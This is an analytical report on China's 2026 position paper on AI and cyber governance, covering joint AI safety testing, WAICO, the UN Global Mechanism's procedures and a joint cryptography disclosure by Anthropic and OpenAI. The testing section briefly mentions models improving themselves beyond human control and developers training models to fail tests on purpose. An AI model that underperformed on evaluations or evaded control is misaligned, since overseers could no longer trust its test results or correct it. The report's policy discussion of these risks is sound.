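TC260's framework is guidance and is not part of the registration system, but it covers dangers that also worry Western testers. The committee warned that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI systems have begun to improve themselves in ways that people may not be able to predict or control. China and Western governments could probably agree on much of a list of dangerous abilities.

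### International testing without China

The closest thing to a shared testing system is a network of government AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put risk assessment and safety testing of the most advanced models first in its preview of the agenda. The network's founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China was not among them, though it had signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit in Britain a year earlier. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

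The network has shown that joint testing is possible but difficult. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Three friendly governments had trouble getting the same score, so rivals will need very exact instructions.

China says it wants wider cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). At the July side event, an organiser from the Paris Peace Forum said that no country could close the gap in evidence about models' hacking abilities by itself. To help, the forum had just launched INTECH, a network of AI and cybersecurity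 specialists that can compare evidence but cannot make developers hand over their models.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

Testers most need a version of the model without safeguards, which would also be a powerful weapon for anyone who stole it. The tests need protection too, because a developer that knows the tasks in advance can train a model to pass them, or to fail them on purpose. A good hacking test may contain a working attack on real software, and some governments use classified knowledge in tests about weapons. Sharing these tests would show a rival which attacks a government knows about.

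Export law is another obstacle. In June, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, an order that would have cut off any foreign tester. An international testing body would need standing exemptions from such orders in both the United States and China.

China's principle of digital sovereignty also makes it hard to attach consequences to a model's risk grade. If each country may choose its own AI products, a global body can only inform that choice, not forbid a country from using a high-risk model. The information may be enough for a ministry comparing two models, but it is not enough to protect people in other countries whom an attacker could harm with such a model.

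States could keep testing at home and share only their methods and results. Every institute would also test the same open-weight model, as the network did with Llama, to check that their scores are comparable. This arrangement resembles the mutual recognition that China suggested in 2025. No government would have to show its secret models to a rival, but a government could still hide a bad result for its own leading company.

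Foreign testers could reduce this risk by sending sealed tasks to the developer's country, where a team that both sides accept would run them and return only the scores. The testers would never hold the model, and the developer would not see the tasks beforehand. The testers would still need proof that the model they tested is the one the developer sells. Anyone can check this for an open-weight model by comparing the files, but users of a hosted model cannot see whether the developer has changed it.

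Starting with open-weight models would avoid most arguments about access. But Chinese companies make the best ones, so China would be at a disadvantage: its models would face the most scrutiny, while the strongest American models would not be covered. The two countries have at least some common ground. In a July statement, APEC (2026), a forum of Pacific economies that includes both, encouraged members to support open-source models with strong safeguards, and a shared test could establish which safeguards are strong.

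Testers could also begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which neither Beijing nor Washington wants. Both have reason to keep their own hackers' abilities secret, but much less reason to hide how easily a criminal gang could use a public model. A CISS report from March 2026 describes talks on this kind of misuse with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In May, according to CISS, the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments could use that dialogue to agree on a short list of tasks and try them on one Chinese and one American open-weight model. But other states would then receive a test written by two great powers, which is close to the "small-circle governance" that China condemns in its paper.

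## Whether governments, companies or smaller groups of states should make the rules

China wants governments to make the rules for cyberspace and AI together, preferably at the UN. In its position paper, it opposes companies governing in place of states, "small-circle governance" replacing international governance, and any country imposing its rules on others. But China has also founded an AI organisation in Shanghai that critics consider a small circle of its own.

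### What China rejects

Companies already make many of the rules for AI. They decide what their models refuse to do, which countries may use them and when to withdraw them. China objects to such rules only when they take the place of public ones.

Chinese diplomats usually use "small circles" to mean groups led by the United States and its allies. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that cybersecurity governance should be free of "small circles and group politics", as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The complaint has some basis. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the UN has counted 118 countries that do not take part in any influential international process on AI governance. The G7 countries belonged to all seven initiatives in that count.

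The ban on imposing rules is the hardest to apply. The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June seems to violate it. But the EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, and China's suspended rare-earth rules would have covered goods made abroad. China does not explain whether a condition for entering a market, or for buying a country's materials, counts as imposing a rule.

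### How the internet came to be run by both

Multilateral governance means that governments make the rules, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers, academics and civil society. The internet is governed in both ways, largely because governments became involved late.

The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, but left most technical decisions to the engineers who built it. They published their proposals openly and adopted what worked. Their successors still do this in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone may take part and participants look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes.

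In 1998 the US government handed coordination of domain names and internet addresses to ICANN, a new non-profit company in California, under a contract that kept Washington in charge of oversight. China and many developing countries wanted an intergovernmental body instead, and states argued about this at a UN summit in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. ICANN kept its role, and the UN started an annual Internet Governance Forum for discussion, with no power to make decisions. The United States gave up its contractual oversight of ICANN in 2016.

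At the same summit, states agreed that internet management should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of governments, companies and civil society. China's 2026 paper uses the same three adjectives but adds "the leading role of the government". In ICANN, by contrast, governments advise the board through a committee, according to the United Nations transcript of its representative's remarks to the Global Mechanism in July. The board can reject even the committee's unanimous advice if 60 percent of board members agree.

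The main argument for multilateral governance is that governments can speak for whole populations and enforce what they agree. Every state has a seat, including those with no technology companies. When companies make the rules, the countries where those companies are based have far more influence than others. But many governments don't answer to their populations, and even elected ones may agree on rules that suit their police and intelligence agencies.

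Supporters of multistakeholder governance reply that the people who build and run networks know what will work, and that critics of governments also deserve a hearing. The American delegate went further in July, saying that private Western companies had created cyberspace, a claim that leaves out the Defense Department's funding. Multistakeholder meetings also favour those who can afford to attend, and a company like Microsoft can send many more people than a volunteer group in Malawi.

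### The dispute over who could attend in July

Non-governmental groups that want to attend the Global Mechanism's formal meetings must apply each year. A group can attend unless at least one state objects. When states agreed on this procedure in 2025, they encouraged each other to use it "judiciously" and to give the general basis for an objection. The chair may then consult the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them.

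Eight states objected to applicants for the 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, they maintained their objections after the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, consulted them all. The Netherlands said that states had blocked 50 of 92 applicants, while the EU gave the total as 50 of 70. Russia alone had blocked 43, including the EU's institute for security studies and a centre for cyber law at the University of Łódź in Poland. Britain said that six of those blocked had taken part in the Global Mechanism's predecessor.

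Russia said these groups could not contribute impartially because they blamed states for cyberattacks without good evidence or spread propaganda. It also complained that Russian groups had been turned away. Estonia, acting for the EU, had objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company under EU sanctions. Estonia said the company's group held a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the FSB was a client of the company.

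Both sides therefore used the same power for political reasons. The EU blocked one company over its links to an intelligence service and published its reasons beforehand, while Russia blocked dozens of groups and gave only a general explanation after others complained. Estonia also rejected Russia's standard, arguing that criticising a state is not propaganda. If such criticism counted as propaganda, any government could exclude the researchers who had caught its hackers.

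Three days before the session, 37 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, Access Now and the Media Foundation for West Africa, had signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They accepted that states may object, but argued that so many objections had turned a safeguard into a general bar on participation. They asked states to explain their objections, reconsider them and keep the excluded groups informed.

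Some of the strongest support came from small countries. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, said it had few experts of its own and those shut out were often the partners it depended on most. It said the objecting states' silence greatly harmed the others, though it did not question the right to object.

China's delegate supported the participation of non-governmental groups in principle, provided that they followed the agreed procedure, and wanted the same procedure for the Global Mechanism's thematic groups. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the delegate suggested that non-governmental groups could meet interested states in another conference room, and that states could adopt any advice they found useful as national practice. The delegate argued that the Global Mechanism itself should reach conclusions that every country can accept, because only those can become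 global rules.

This is a good reason to leave decisions to states, but hardly anyone disputed that. Chile and Kiribati, which both criticised the objections, said explicitly that only states should negotiate and decide. It is a weaker reason to move the discussion elsewhere, because a country with one diplomat on the subject cannot follow two meetings at once, and Global Partners Digital pointed out that advice is much less useful after states have settled the text.

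Outside groups can also bring facts that governments have little reason to collect about themselves. Access Now told the July session in its *Oral Statement* (2026) that it and its partners had documented 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, 125 of them in conflict situations.

Non-governmental groups are not always independent of governments, however. Fourteen accredited organisations asked to speak at a separate meeting for such groups. One was the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, a university run by Russia's foreign ministry, which called for legally binding agreements, as Russia does. Another was FIRST, an association of 874 cyberattack response teams, some of which belong to governments.

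China's paper calls for "participation of all stakeholders", but under the procedure that China defended in July, a stakeholder can take part only if no state objects.

### Two companies and their cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", a better example of private governance than any China could have cited in July. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and had told the US government. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks.

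A bank in Nairobi relies on much the same encryption as a bank in New York. Yet two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, decided who may study its weaknesses, and the only government they are known to have told is their own. That government wanted more control, and its National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports" (December 2026). The companies did not announce a pause.

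States might not have done better together. Telling 193 governments about the software flaws would have meant telling many intelligence services, including some that would use the flaws before anyone could fix them. The United States sometimes keeps software flaws secret so that its agencies can use them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, which also gives the state early knowledge of them.

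In "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the restrictions only provide time for repairs, and other countries need a warning before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

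Under one of the 2015 UN norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. Companies could follow the same idea by reporting a vulnerability first to the experts who maintain the affected systems, then giving every government the remedy at the same time. Engineers would still decide most of the details, but no country would get better protection because the company that found the vulnerability was based there.

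### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI

China's preferred forum for AI governance is the UN. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance and warned against letting individual countries and a few companies monopolise AI resources. In a June white paper, China had promised to uphold the UN's "central" role and said it saw no need to replace the existing international system, according to Orange Wang (2026), in *The white paper making China's case for new rules*.

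The UN General Assembly established two bodies on AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do, and it does not cover military AI. Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups. Two are Chinese: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai.

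The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it, and very few companies and countries can train the most advanced models. The United States produced about 59 significant models in 2025, more than half of the world's total, and most significant models worldwide came from private companies. This supports China's worry about private power, though Chinese companies also contribute to the concentration. The panel had only a few months to write the report and listed many gaps in the evidence, including on whether the tools for governing AI work.

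The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, China's main channel on the issue, brings together all 193 UN members, and companies, academics and civil society may also speak. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will hold the next in New York in May 2027. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that the Dialogue cannot produce binding rules and that states are not discussing a treaty on AI.

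Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues that China supports the UN selectively, favouring its more state-centred parts over the Internet Governance Forum. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

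Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July, five days before China presented its position paper in New York. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, ten of the founders were African and twelve were Asian. The others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and three European countries (Belarus, Russia and Serbia).

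WAICO deals only with civilian AI. According to Magliveras, its functions include matching members that need AI with those that can supply it, training people and supporting open-source development. It is also meant to coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to bring them closer to the UN's work. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria, but WAICO's Council must approve each application. A member may leave with at least a year's notice.

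The Council decides by consensus if it can. If every effort at consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. China has no veto under these rules. In an organisation of 38 members, for example, at least 26 would have to attend, and if exactly 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision.

Members pay annual contributions based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Although WAICO's founder warns against private governance, the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's purposes.

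More countries have signed since July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, Yicai reported. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that this threshold is very low, because WAICO could start work with three members and hold meetings with only two.

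| Body | Who decides | Role of companies and other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism | All UN members, by consensus | May attend formal meetings if no state objects |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nobody; it is for discussion | May speak |
| WAICO | Its member states, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | May give money if the Council agrees |
| ICANN | Its board | Develop policy; governments advise |

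### Whether WAICO is a small circle

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". WAICO's 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. India's World says that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the first 29 and that none is likely to join.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, replied at a briefing for diplomats in New York on 31 July that WAICO was open to all countries and would complement the UN by concentrating on training, technical cooperation and practical uses of AI, according to China Daily (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had attended the signing. At Fu's briefing, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, welcomed the Shanghai conference but said that the UN should remain "the inclusive home for AI governance".

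WAICO is more open than the G7, whose last new member, Russia, was later suspended. It also promises access to computing power, which many governments want. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, said at the briefing that the promises made in Shanghai were important because computing power was the binding constraint for most African countries. Asia Times argued that countries used to following other people's AI rules should accept an invitation to help write some, even one shaped by China's interests.

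Caster objects that WAICO can have influence without replacing any UN body. By training officials, coordinating research and setting standards, it can make China's approach seem normal, and its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. China's answer about open membership does not address this, because an open organisation can still have a dominant member. A country that joins later can vote, but China has already written much of the agenda and will probably supply much of the technology.

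Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, suggests that WAICO may give China a lasting base of support for its positions at the UN. There was little sign of this at the July session. Serbia signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July and four days later aligned itself with the EU's statement regretting the exclusion of non-governmental groups. Georgia also supported that statement, and signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. Brazil, another founding member, wanted the thematic groups to draw on outside expertise. These examples concern only one issue, and WAICO had not begun to operate, but these governments evidently did not think joining it obliged them to share China's view of who should make the rules.

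WAICO is not a small circle if the term means a closed club. It could still become one in practice if a majority of its members adopted technical standards and China then presented them at the UN as the world's view. China's paper condemns small-circle governance only when it replaces international governance, and almost any group, including the Western-led ones, can promise not to replace it.

### The American position

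The United States once led the UN's work on AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which states adopted without a vote. But under President Trump, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

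In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Kratsios repeated that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, that the United States rejected global governance of AI. In January, President Trump had ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training for poorer countries. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, argues that this kind of retreat gives Beijing an opportunity to show leadership and win support for its state-centred vision.

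The United States has not withdrawn from every forum. In July, its delegate told the Global Mechanism that serious work required outside expertise, and compared a cyber meeting without technical groups to a farming convention without farmers. The United States had not objected to any of the applicants. It also chaired the G20 in 2026, and on 2 September the group's ministers issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. China took part in the statement, which favoured innovation and worker training. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presented the statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO.

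The G20 leaves out most countries, but China is a member and is unlikely to call it a small circle. So China's objection to small circles seems to depend partly on whether it belongs to them.

The American position is also contradictory. Washington rejects global AI rules in the name of innovation and freedom from central control, yet its June order against Anthropic subjected other countries to a rule they had no part in making. China says it wants to prevent this, but a UN agreement could not easily do so without American consent. The scientific panel found that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's top computing clusters, so an agreement it refused to join would leave most of the computing power for advanced AI outside the rules.

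## How the UN body handles the paper's proposals

China's proposals can become agreed UN norms only if no member of the Global Mechanism objects. China presented them to the plenary in July 2026. Most states that spoke about norms there wanted to apply the existing ones before writing more. The Global Mechanism's two thematic groups, which do the detailed work, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

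### From expert groups to a permanent body

Russia raised the security of ICTs in the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later assigned the subject to groups of governmental experts, each made up of 15 to 25 officials from selected countries. Six groups met between 2004 and 2021. Four agreed on reports, including the 2015 group that wrote the 11 norms, and two ended without one, most recently in 2017.

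After that failure, the United States wanted another expert group, while Russia wanted a working group open to every state. The General Assembly voted for both in 2018. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), both bodies reached consensus in 2021, but running two processes at once strained the resources of smaller states in particular, and many states called for a single process.

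A second open working group ran from 2021 to July 2025 and ended with a consensus report that completed the design of the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism inherited the 11 norms and its predecessors' practice of deciding by consensus.

A text can pass by consensus without every state's support as long as none objects, but this requirement still removes a great deal. In July, Switzerland complained on behalf of 33 states that the 2025 report had left out explicit language on humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. Iran, on the other side, complained that the reports had never included several threats it had raised for years, including "monopoly in internet governance".

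Even an uncontroversial idea can take years to carry out. The working group began discussing a UN web portal for cybersecurity cooperation and training in 2022, and states agreed to create it in the 2025 report. According to the UN transcript, the Secretariat was still developing the portal in July 2026, with money that India had pledged.

### From a paper to an agreed text

According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, the Global Mechanism reports to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The mechanism's plenary meets once a year. States can present papers there and speak on five subjects: threats, norms, international law, measures to build confidence between governments, and capacity building.

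The thematic groups meet between plenaries. The first addresses specific security challenges and draws on all five subjects, while the second works on capacity building. According to a United Nations transcript, the groups can hear from experts nominated by states, discuss a changing list of topics and draft recommendations. A review conference in 2030 will decide how many thematic groups to run over the following four years and what they should cover.

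| Step | Who decides | Can one state stop a proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a paper | The state that wrote it | No |
| Choosing a thematic group's topic | Disputed: the chair after consultations, or all states by consensus | Only if the choice needs consensus |
| Sending recommendations to the plenary | States, under arrangements they are still discussing | Yes, if they keep to consensus |
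| Adopting a text in the plenary | All states, by consensus | Yes |
| Endorsing it in the General Assembly | All states, by a vote if necessary | No |

*The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, from the EU-funded cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, calls the consensus rule a "de facto veto" for any state. It also notes that a permanent body has no deadline. The old working groups had to agree before their mandates ran out or end with nothing. China can now bring back the same proposals every year, and its opponents can keep refusing them without threatening the body's survival.

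A state can get around a veto by taking a resolution straight to the First Committee, where it needs only a majority. The two rival bodies came about this way in 2018. But such a resolution would not be binding, and governments that voted against a norm would be unlikely to follow it. China would also have to explain why it had abandoned its view that only conclusions acceptable to every country can become global rules.

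### China's presentation on 21 July

China presented the paper on the second morning of the session, during the debate on threats. According to the United Nations transcript, China asked the Secretariat to circulate the paper to all members as an official document.

The speech was more pointed than the paper. China accused "a certain country" of seeking "unrivaled supremacy", using big technology companies as digital defence contractors, and coercing others into taking sides under the guise of cybersecurity, trust and innovation. China also came closer than in the paper to defining its new principle, saying that the right to choose a path of digital development and AI technologies, products and services "lies at the heart of digital sovereignty".

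The transcript also has China calling for "new international rules", as Xinhua reported in Chinese, and not merely for updated ones.

That afternoon, China named four subjects for new norms: data security, critical infrastructure, supply chains and AI's effect on cybersecurity. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted a "barrier" for the most advanced AI models to guard against security and geopolitical risks. It also wanted universal, non-discriminatory norms on data, and common rules and standards for supply chain security. It asked the first thematic group to seriously consider all of these proposals.

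Chinese officials had presented digital sovereignty as the paper's new principle, but it was not one of the four subjects. The proposed norm on supply chains comes closest to it, since China wants that norm to prevent politically motivated fragmentation. China may prefer that other governments repeat the phrase rather than negotiate over it. A norm on digital sovereignty would need a definition, and states would then ask whether the term also covers censorship or China's own export controls.

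None of the eleven states that spoke after China in the debate on threats mentioned the paper. The United States, the most likely target of China's accusations, did not use its right of reply in that debate, although Iran and Israel used theirs. In the debate on norms, none of the 19 speakers immediately after China named the paper. The chair's summary of the discussion on threats included AI, critical infrastructure and supply chains, but not the right to choose technology.

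This silence is weak evidence of how much support the paper has. Delegations mostly read statements prepared in advance, and China formally submitted the paper only around the time of the session. The summary was also deliberately incomplete.

Some states raised related concerns. Nicaragua said that sanctions restrict developing countries' access to software, digital services and finance. Zimbabwe said that capacity building should not create technological dependence. On the last day, the African Union called for cooperation based on "respect for digital sovereignty", but did not mention China or define the term.

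France raised concerns similar to China's about access and testing. It warned of a new divide between those who have access to the most advanced AI models and everyone else, and between those who can assess the models' risks independently and those who cannot. China proposed new rules, but France wanted the thematic groups to work out how the existing framework, especially the voluntary norms, applies to these problems.

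The American delegate, who spoke before China, said the thematic group on capacity building should discuss how "U.S. industry expertise" could help close gaps in cybersecurity. For a poorer country with a weak response team, this offer is more practical than a right to choose, though accepting it could make the country more dependent on American suppliers.

### Whether the Global Mechanism should deal with AI

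Many states described AI as a cybersecurity problem in July. Germany said that AI makes convincing fraud easier to produce and especially strains small countries, which have fewer people to repair vulnerable systems. States disagree about how much further the Global Mechanism should go.

New Zealand noted that other UN processes already deal with AI governance, and said the Global Mechanism should concentrate on building a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Israel also warned against duplicating other international work. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, an AI-assisted summary that its staff checked, lists avoiding duplication among the main requests in the debate on threats.

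Switzerland wanted discussions to cover malicious uses of AI against critical infrastructure, as well as attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data. But it thought states should implement the existing norms before developing new ones.

Brazil did not oppose new norms for AI, but it gave a reason why the old ones might be enough. It said the 11 norms had lasted because they cover actions rather than particular technologies. A government that shuts down a foreign hospital's computers breaks the same norm whether it uses human hackers or an AI agent.

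This argument is less convincing for what happens before an attack. Under one of the 11 norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools, but a general-purpose model that is good at hacking is not obviously a malicious tool. The norms also don't specify whether a government should have such a model tested before its release. To set a common expectation on this, states would have to agree on a new interpretation or a new norm.

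China argued that the danger from AI used to be theoretical but is now real. South Korea partly agreed, saying that advanced models had changed the threat since the July 2025 report and that the Global Mechanism should discuss AI-enabled attacks in more depth. But it too gave priority to the existing norms.

Under New Zealand's approach, the Global Mechanism could still consider part of China's paper. For example, states could compare how well models find and exploit software flaws, because this directly affects cybersecurity. A right to buy the AI of one's choice would be much harder to include because it mainly concerns trade and development. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would suit it better, but that body only holds discussions. The Global Mechanism can adopt recommendations, so China has a practical reason to raise AI there.

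### New rules or the existing ones

Both sides can cite the Global Mechanism's mandate. Its agenda item on norms covers putting existing norms into practice but recognises that states may develop more over time. The item on international law includes possible new binding obligations, "if appropriate".

Iran relied on this mandate in July. It complained that states had worked on applying the old norms but had no comparable process for writing new ones, and asked the chair to compile members' proposals into a draft. Like China, it wanted norms on data security, but it also wanted them on the accountability of private companies and the use of ICTs for sanctions.

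Cuba went further and called for a broad, legally binding agreement with permanent monitoring. It argued that voluntary norms depend on political will, and that the yearly rise in attacks shows they are not enough. Russia has also sought a treaty and circulated a concept for a UN convention in 2023. China asked only for new norms within the existing framework, whose norms are voluntary, so its position in July was closer to Iran's than to Cuba's.

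The United States rejected a treaty, saying that a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others and that the Global Mechanism should not waste effort "searching for gaps that do not exist". Ukraine added that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia violates it anyway. The EU considers existing international law fit for purpose, and pointed out that more than 100 states have published positions on how it applies online, individually or through regional groups.

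Cuba and the United States both cited continuing attacks as evidence in the argument over a treaty. The attacks show that voluntary norms fail to stop some governments, but not that a treaty would do better. A treaty would, however, add legal consequences. A state that breaks a binding rule owes reparation, and its victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that international law permits in response to a breach. Breaking a voluntary norm has these consequences only if the same act also violates international law.

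The most awkward opposition for China came from small developing countries, which China says should have more influence over the rules. Tonga, speaking for 15 members of the Pacific Islands Forum, including Australia and New Zealand, said the priority must be to carry out the 11 existing norms. The group also warned against moving to binding obligations before states have enough lawyers to understand the current ones. Speaking for itself, Tonga said that drafting new language takes time away from helping states use the language they have.

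In June 2025, for example, ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, hit Tonga's national health information system and forced hospitals back to pen and paper. Under existing norms, states should already avoid damaging such systems and help victims that ask, and a new norm would not have given Tonga more technicians. Tonga received help from its partners and later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly attributing the attack to an affiliate of a known criminal group.

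Botswana considered the 11 norms sufficient when combined with the UN Charter and existing international law. It said developing countries' lack of technical capacity mattered more than the argument over new norms. Kiribati said it could not spare the officials for an open-ended renegotiation.

Several countries were more open to new norms. Armenia and the Philippines said that further voluntary norms might be useful over time. Thailand was willing to discuss them as long as they did not demand more than states could manage or exclude countries from technology. The second condition resembles China's objection to exclusive arrangements. Brazil argued that states could apply existing norms and write new ones at the same time, if they did both by consensus.

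Given these positions, China may be able to win agreement, but probably only on something modest. A short addition on AI and critical infrastructure, written as guidance on the 2015 norms, would be easier for the Pacific states and the EU to accept than four new norms. The 2021 expert report is a precedent because it explained how to carry out the 11 norms without adding any.

### Who chooses the topics

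The thematic groups can take up only a few subjects, so whoever chooses those subjects has considerable influence over China's proposals. In March the chair, Egriselda López, proposed that each group have one facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. She later named Australia and Egypt for the group on security challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on capacity building.

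China objected to this procedure on 20 July, the day before it presented the paper. According to the UN transcript, it said that in more than 20 years of UN cyber talks nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus. Nicaragua and Venezuela also argued that all members should elect or approve facilitators, according to UNIDIR.

China wanted states either to reach consensus on topics or to let each country raise the questions it considers important. It said the chair should not pick the subjects that seem to have the most support, because this would turn consensus into a kind of voting. It added that the groups' informal status did not give anyone unlimited discretion. It also wanted states to settle the topics before finding suitable experts, so that the experts did not set the agenda.

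Some delegations had cited "UN practice" in support of the chair. China replied that the UN has many practices. For example, the First Committee votes when it cannot agree, while other committees try to adopt everything by consensus. The Global Mechanism therefore had to decide on its own rules.

Germany considered the appointments the chair's decision. It wanted López and the facilitators to propose a topic after consulting states, and named ransomware and critical infrastructure as the two topics with wide support. New Zealand called the groups' informality "a feature, not a bug", and warned that a group that tried to do too much might achieve nothing. South Korea was willing to back the chair's proposals if she had consulted widely. Kiribati took no side on the appointments but feared that states would spend the months before December arguing about procedure.

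China has a reasonable point about the chair's power, because choosing some topics means leaving out others. But one of its alternatives, requiring consensus on topics, would let the United States keep China's proposals off the agenda and let China block discussion of state-backed hacking. The other would let every country add its own questions, so China's paper would be discussed, but so would dozens of others, in meetings that last only a few days.

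China's insistence on consensus also makes its own programme harder to achieve. Consensus lets China block rules it dislikes, but it also lets the United States do the same, and the United States said in July that it saw no gaps to fill.

### How the session closed, and what followed

López closed the session on 24 July by asking for flexibility. She promised to preserve consensus but said that it could not become "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal". She planned to circulate a proposal for the thematic groups in late August. El Salvador, her own country, would ask the First Committee to endorse the July plenary and the thematic groups' meetings, and she expected the committee to do so without a vote. She did not mention China's paper in her closing remarks or commit the groups to any of its proposals.

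The chair kept to her timetable. According to UNIDIR, she wrote to states on 31 August about the groups' topics and a consultation on them, and on 10 September about the pool of experts. On 16 November she sent the guiding questions for the December discussions.

The first group will discuss emerging ICT threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The second will discuss the basic capacities countries need to protect such infrastructure and carry out the existing framework. Both groups will start from the same problem, which is close to what Germany had asked for.

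The choice of topic suits some of China's proposals much better than others. China can raise its ban on sabotage, and it can argue that hospitals and power companies need to know which AI models are good at hacking. It can also raise supply chain issues that affect the equipment these organizations use. Common principles for cross-border data are further from the topic, and a country's right to choose its AI products is further still.

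Outside the Global Mechanism, China kept using the principle to argue against American pressure, which it can do without agreement at the UN. Its foreign ministry spokesperson made such an argument in August.

Delegations in the December meetings can draft recommendations but cannot adopt a new norm. States could do that at the 2027 plenary at the earliest. López will also chair that plenary, and states have not yet settled how the groups' results will reach it. Kiribati suggested that states spend the first years applying the 11 norms and then use the review conference to consider, based on that experience, whether they need more.
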